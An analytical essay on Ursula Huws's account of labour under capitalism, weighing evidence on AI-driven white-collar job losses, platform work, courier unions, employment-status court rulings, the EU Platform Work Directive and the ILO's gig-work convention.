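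Demand for freelancers began to fall when AI models were much weaker than they are now. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job posts on a large freelance platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, as Huws's cycle would predict, because the standard parts of a job are automated first.

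In a photo caption, The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". This is only a forecast, but it concerns the kind of work that Huws's argument depends on. Her 2017 post presents platforms for casual services, such as dog-walking and gardening, as a source of profitable new industries.

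Figures for whole economies are harder to interpret. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in a group of American white-collar industries, which produce more than 40% of GDP, peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026, although their output kept growing. Other private employment rose by 4.1% in the same period. Displacement without enough reinstatement would produce this combination of growing output and fewer workers.

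Estimates of the shortfall in white-collar jobs depend heavily on how analysts define white-collar work and project its growth. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 1.9% yearly growth of 2015–2019 to 2026 and found employment about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that path. Within a year, a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, where Levanon is chief economist, put the gap at 1.5 million, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). Both analyses attribute the gap mainly to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

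The November report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing suggests it can't be the only one. White-collar employment in Levanon's industries peaked in the month of ChatGPT's release, before companies could have replaced many people with it. Interest rates were rising then, and some firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI is a more plausible reason for the gap in 2026, when the models could do far more of the work, but its effect can't be separated from the other causes using the employment totals.

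### How Huws could reply

Huws doesn't seem to have published a statement on generative AI, so any reply has to come from her earlier work. The strongest reply is that the new jobs did appear, but elsewhere: white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs. Huws never said the new work would go to the same people, and her description of earlier waves fits a graduate who can't find an office job while a builder has plenty of work. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists press headlines from September 2026 about an "AI jobs boom" and an unusually good job market for Americans without degrees.

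She could also point out that AI has created an industry of the kind she predicted. The podcast episode *Is AI harvesting your knowledge on the cheap?* (The Interface, 2026) describes a boom in "AI training", in which graduates and specialists teach their knowledge to models, one small task at a time. This closely resembles the first stage of her account of public services, where managers write down what experienced staff know so that others can replace them.

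But training AI can't be relied on to provide future employment. Unlike a photocopier, which needs repairs for as long as an office uses it, a model needs no more training in a skill once it has learned it. Trainers will have work only while people have valuable knowledge that models lack. The many jobs on building sites and in care homes are safer for now because robots still can't do most of the work, but that protection would disappear if engineers overcame robots' limitations.

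A final reply is that companies need customers. In the interview, Huws takes up Rosa Luxemburg's argument that workers can never buy everything they produce, because their wages are worth less than the goods, so capital must always look for buyers elsewhere. If machines did most of the work, wages would buy even less. This is a good reason to doubt that capitalism could run smoothly without paid workers, but not to expect companies to hire them, because no single company gains by paying people it doesn't need so that they can buy from its competitors.

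## Online platforms, bargaining power and union organisation

Credit for investing in new products and services was scarce after the 2008 crisis, and *The Hassle of Housework* explains the rise of household platforms partly by this shortage. A taxi firm or hotel chain has to buy cars or buildings that lose value, but a platform needs only a website that matches customers with people who already own a car or a set of tools. The platform takes a share of what these people earn. Huws describes this share as a rent on other people's investments.

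Before the crisis, Elance (founded in 1999), oDesk (2003) and Amazon Mechanical Turk (2005) were already matching clients with people who did digital tasks. TaskRabbit applied the same method to household jobs in 2008 and Uber to taxi rides in 2009. Scarce credit explains how these companies started better than how they grew, because investors soon provided plenty of money. Huws's 2016 paper cites a figure of nearly $300 million in venture capital for crowdsourcing in 2011 alone.

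If a passenger pays £20 for a ride and the platform keeps £5, the driver has to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of the remaining £15. If nobody wants a ride, the platform loses only its £5 commission, but the driver still has to pay for her car.

"Rent" describes the use of the car better than the driving. Huws says that when a household finds its cleaner through a platform, servant labour becomes capitalist service labour, which means that the company keeps part of the value the cleaner produces. If the £5 is rent, the driver resembles a trader who pays for a market stall, but if it is surplus value, she resembles an employee. Courts in several countries have had to decide whether such drivers are traders or employees.

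Platforms manage workers closely. They expect workers to be available at short notice, track them during the job and ask customers to rate the result, and a worker can lose pay over a bad rating. The app also defines the task in advance, so a cleaner has less chance to negotiate extra pay with the householder for cleaning the windows.

Food couriers usually earn a fee per delivery. Mogno (2018), in *A new global challenge against platform capitalism*, points out that they are not paid for the hours they spend waiting in squares and on street corners. At £4 a delivery, a courier makes £12 in an hour with three orders and £4 in an hour with one. The platform has little reason to limit the number of couriers, since waiting couriers cost it almost nothing and help the food arrive sooner.

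### Logged labour

In the 2016 paper, Huws calls this way of organising work "logged labour", using "logged" in three senses. Managers cut work into standard pieces, as lumberjacks cut trees into logs; they keep a continuous record of what workers do; and workers have to log on to a website or app to get work.

Huws finds this pattern in skilled private-sector jobs, public services, creative work, low-paid services and the informal economy. Office staff use online systems to book rooms and claim expenses, tasks that a secretary used to do. Public employees work to procedures and targets that prepare a service for outsourcing. Freelance designers pitch for each project in a standard format. One British pub chain had 21,000 workers on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work.

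Online platforms paradoxically make work more formal and less secure at the same time. A window-cleaner who used to take cash now leaves a record of every payment and every hour, but is no surer of having work next week. Huws adds that outsiders gain, because personal contacts count for less when clients compare standard profiles.

The three kinds of logging don't always occur together, however. An office worker who records her hours online doesn't have to log on each morning to find out whether she has a job. This difference matters a lot for bargaining, and using one term for all three kinds obscures it. Huws herself says that the model is still forming and has barely reached many sectors.

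### Counting platform workers

Huws and her colleagues surveyed seven European countries in 2016 and 2017, mostly through online panels of about 2,000 adults in each. The share of respondents who used platforms at least weekly to find work in other people's homes ranged from 2.4% in Sweden to 8.9% in Italy. The share who bought such services at least once a year ranged from 10% in Germany to 23.8% in Britain and averaged 16.7%.

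Of those who did this work weekly, 84.9% were also customers at least once a year. Using a platform to find household help was not significantly linked to income. Huws concludes that, in Western Europe at least, this trade takes place within the working class rather than between masters and servants.

Online panels let researchers ask many people in several countries the same questions at a reasonable cost. But panel members have volunteered to answer questions on the internet, often for small rewards, so they are probably more likely than other people to look for work there. Careless answers can also distort small percentages. In a sample of 2,000, Sweden's 2.4% is 48 people. If 1% of the sample ticked "yes" to everything, 20 of those 48 would not be platform workers.

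Such people would also have ticked the box for customers. The 84.9% figure is about five times the average for the whole population, and careless answers could account for part of that gap. The figure is therefore weak evidence for a conclusion about class.

An earlier British survey gives another reason for caution. In January 2016, 11% of working-age respondents told Huws and Joyce that they earned money through platforms, and 46% of those said they did taxi or other driving work. That would mean about one working-age person in twenty did such work, which is hard to believe. In her 2017 post for LSE Business Review, Huws reports that 2.5% of workers got more than half their income from platforms, which is a better guide to how many people depend on them.

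Later estimates vary just as much. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives about 43 million platform workers in the European Union, a figure that began as a forecast for 2025. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million worldwide in 2023. Such totals depend heavily on whether someone who did one job last year counts as a platform worker.

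*Platform work*, a page by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, presents a newer survey, published in May 2026, of 3,830 people in 15 member states who work for platforms entirely online. Most are men, most are highly educated, and most sell skilled professional services. The survey can't confirm or correct the figures for work in people's homes, and it doesn't show how common platform workers are because it questioned no one else. It found that intrusive algorithmic management was widespread, so logging has reached professional work.

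Huws and her co-authors (2018) see platform work as an extreme example of changes that also affect regular jobs, so they think researchers shouldn't treat platform workers as a special case. If they are right, the exact number of platform workers matters less, but the evidence for these changes has to come from surveys of ordinary employees.

### Unions and the reserve army

Chapter 4 of *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism* deals with a problem that long predates online platforms. An employer can easily replace one worker who asks for more money, but not a whole workforce. Workers therefore organise together, and then have to decide whom to admit. Feng lists some of the divisions Huws discusses, such as those between manual and mental work, high and low skill, and company and craft unions. Members may also disagree about automation, basic income or climate policy.

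The union does not include what Marx called the reserve army of labour, people without secure work whom employers can hire when needed. Feng includes women, children, migrants and the unemployed in this group. Their presence holds wages down even if they never take anyone's job, because the employer can threaten to hire them.

Suppose a port needs 100 dockers and 150 people can do the work. A union that admits only 100 of them can win its members good pay, but the other 50 then have good reason to work during a strike. If it admits all 150, the employer can't find replacements outside the union, but the members must share 100 jobs. Huws speaks of contradictory forces because both choices have drawbacks.

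Platforms can mobilise a reserve army very quickly. If one courier turns down a badly paid order, the app can offer it to another within seconds. Machines can also serve as a reserve army, as AI models already do for some freelance writers.

Huws is still hopeful. She follows the historian E. P. Thompson, who described how English workers turned from an eighteenth-century crowd into an organised class. She notes that interest in unions and industrial action grew after 2008, and thinks unions may soon agree on how to join forces (p. 78).

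In chapter 8, Huws rejects the idea that workers are becoming a uniform "precariat", a class defined only by insecurity, because many still identify with their occupation and are making new demands (pp. 158–161). Some couriers have a second job in the public sector, where 52.7% of British employees belonged to a union in 2016, and they may bring their experience of unions to courier work.

This last reason is weak. The percentage covers public employees and doesn't show how many of them are also couriers. Belonging to a union at a hospital is also very different from organising a strike against Deliveroo. Overall union membership fell from 23.5% of all employees in 2016 to about 22% in 2023, according to British government statistics, despite a wave of large strikes in 2022.

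### The couriers' federation

Huws's best example is an international organisation of couriers. According to Feng's summary, couriers from 31 countries founded it as a transnational union in Brussels on 31 December 2018. Most of these details appear to be wrong, though it isn't clear whether the mistakes are Feng's or the book's.

GEO's *In Europe, food delivery coops are fighting back against the gig economy* announced the meeting for 25 and 26 October 2018. labournet.tv reports that couriers from 31 collectives and unions attended, which is probably where the number came from. Eurofound's *Transnational Federation of Couriers* lists 12 countries, all European. Other counts differ. Mogno gives 60 workers, and Marxist Student, a partisan source, gives 100 couriers from 34 groups.

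According to the IWW, a small radical union that sent couriers to the summit, participants set up a federation of existing groups, each of which had to be led by couriers. Individuals could only observe. Most of those present came from self-organised collectives without ties to a union. They agreed to demand job security, insurance, guaranteed pay based on a fair definition of working time, and more openness about data and the app, but left the charter and voting rules for later. More than 1,000 riders then cycled through Brussels together.

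Cross-border meetings continued, and Brave New Europe reports that platform workers from 18 countries and 57 organisations came to a Brussels forum in October 2021, although a group in the European Parliament organised that one. Formal agreements have come from national and local bodies instead. Riders in Bologna won a city charter of digital workers' rights in May 2018, according to *Bologna's riders* in Social Europe, and Eurofound records an agreement between Uber and a Belgian union in November 2022. The federation is good evidence that couriers wanted to organise, but not that they could make an international company negotiate.

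### Are platform workers too scattered?

Many people doubted that couriers could organise, because they have no fixed workplace and those who count as self-employed have few legal protections. Huws gives many of the reasons for doubt herself in the 2016 paper, where she describes work as becoming "more interconnected, yet more atomised". Standard tasks make workers easy to replace, and each has to compete with the others for the next job. A student who rides two evenings a week also has less to gain from a long strike than someone who makes a living from deliveries.

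The Brussels couriers are the obvious counterexample. According to Marxist Student, they went on strike and occupied Deliveroo's offices for 48 hours in the winter before the summit, when the company forced them to change from employees to self-employed. Couriers do have a workplace of sorts, since they wait outside the same restaurants and can easily recognise one another by their bags.

A cleaner who works in private homes may never meet a colleague, and a translator may share a platform with people on other continents. The workers in Huws's seven-country figures are therefore among the hardest to organise, while her main example of success, couriers in big cities, is among the easiest. The sceptics are wrong about these couriers, but they may well be right about most other platform workers.

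### Employees or self-employed?

Employment status affects organising because employees usually have stronger rights to bargain, strike and keep their jobs afterwards. British judges ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", a middle category with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Courts elsewhere have since disagreed, as these cases from Eurofound's *All initiatives* show.

| Date | Country | Result |
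|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Belgium | Brussels Labour Court reclassified an Uber driver as an employee |
| June 2025 | Germany | Wolt won a dispute over employment status |
| July 2025 | Portugal | Supreme Court recognised a Glovo courier as an employee |
| January 2026 | Netherlands | Court rejected employee status for Uber drivers as a group |
| February 2026 | Norway | Appeal court classified Wolt couriers as independent contractors |

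Employee status doesn't guarantee platform workers secure jobs either. The German delivery company Lieferando employed its riders directly, then dismissed 2,000 of them in July 2025 as it partly switched to subcontractors. This change resembles the outsourcing of public services that Huws describes. Riders in Berlin went on strike that October for a collective agreement. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery, which would oblige platforms to employ riders themselves.

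The European Union tried to make the rules more uniform with its Platform Work Directive of October 2024. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains the directive's central rule, a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law treats the worker as an employee unless the platform can prove otherwise. A courier who claims sick pay would no longer have to prove her status from records the platform holds.

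The directive also gives workers information about automated systems and human review of important decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports. Openness about the app was one of the couriers' demands in 2018, though crediting their federation with the law would be too generous.

Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed as keywords in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét szolgáló uniós előírásoknak*. For most platform workers in Europe, the presumption of employment doesn't yet exist in practice. Unions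 warn that some of the governments that missed the deadline plan to weaken existing labour law.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a global treaty on gig work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained. The convention covers employees and the self-employed, and both have the right to organise and bargain collectively. But only employees are guaranteed a minimum wage, and governments need only consider one for the self-employed.

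The treaty tells governments to classify workers mainly by the facts of the work and the pay, and Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, notes that it contains no presumption of employment. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this wording still lets countries adopt one. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, but the reading is plausible, since nothing in the relevant article of the treaty rules out a presumption. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and the negotiators ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance that should have come with it.

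The treaty's most useful provision for Huws's argument is probably the right to bargain regardless of employment status, because it would let a union admit couriers without first winning a court case for each of them.

### Public platforms

Feng notes that Huws doesn't rely on unions alone, and points to her next book, *Reinventing the Welfare State* (2020). According to its publisher, Pluto Press, the book proposes legislation for universal workers' rights, discusses universal basic income critically, and outlines a "digital welfare state" that would use publicly controlled platform technology to improve and expand public services.

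Universal rights would make disputes over employment status less important. A basic income would affect the reserve army of labour, since people who can pay for food and rent are freer to refuse a bad job. But it could also lower fees, because someone with another income can afford to accept less.

The case for public platforms follows from Huws's idea of rent. If a customer pays £20 for an hour's cleaning and a private platform keeps £5, a council that could run the same service for £2 would have £3 to divide between the cleaner and the customer. The council would have difficulty finding enough users, because, as Huws explains in a 2016 paper, customers prefer the platform with the most workers, which favours the largest company. It would have a better chance with home care, where it already pays for much of the work and can bring those customers to its platform. Public employers also log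 their staff, so the council would still have to decide how closely its app should rate and track the carers.
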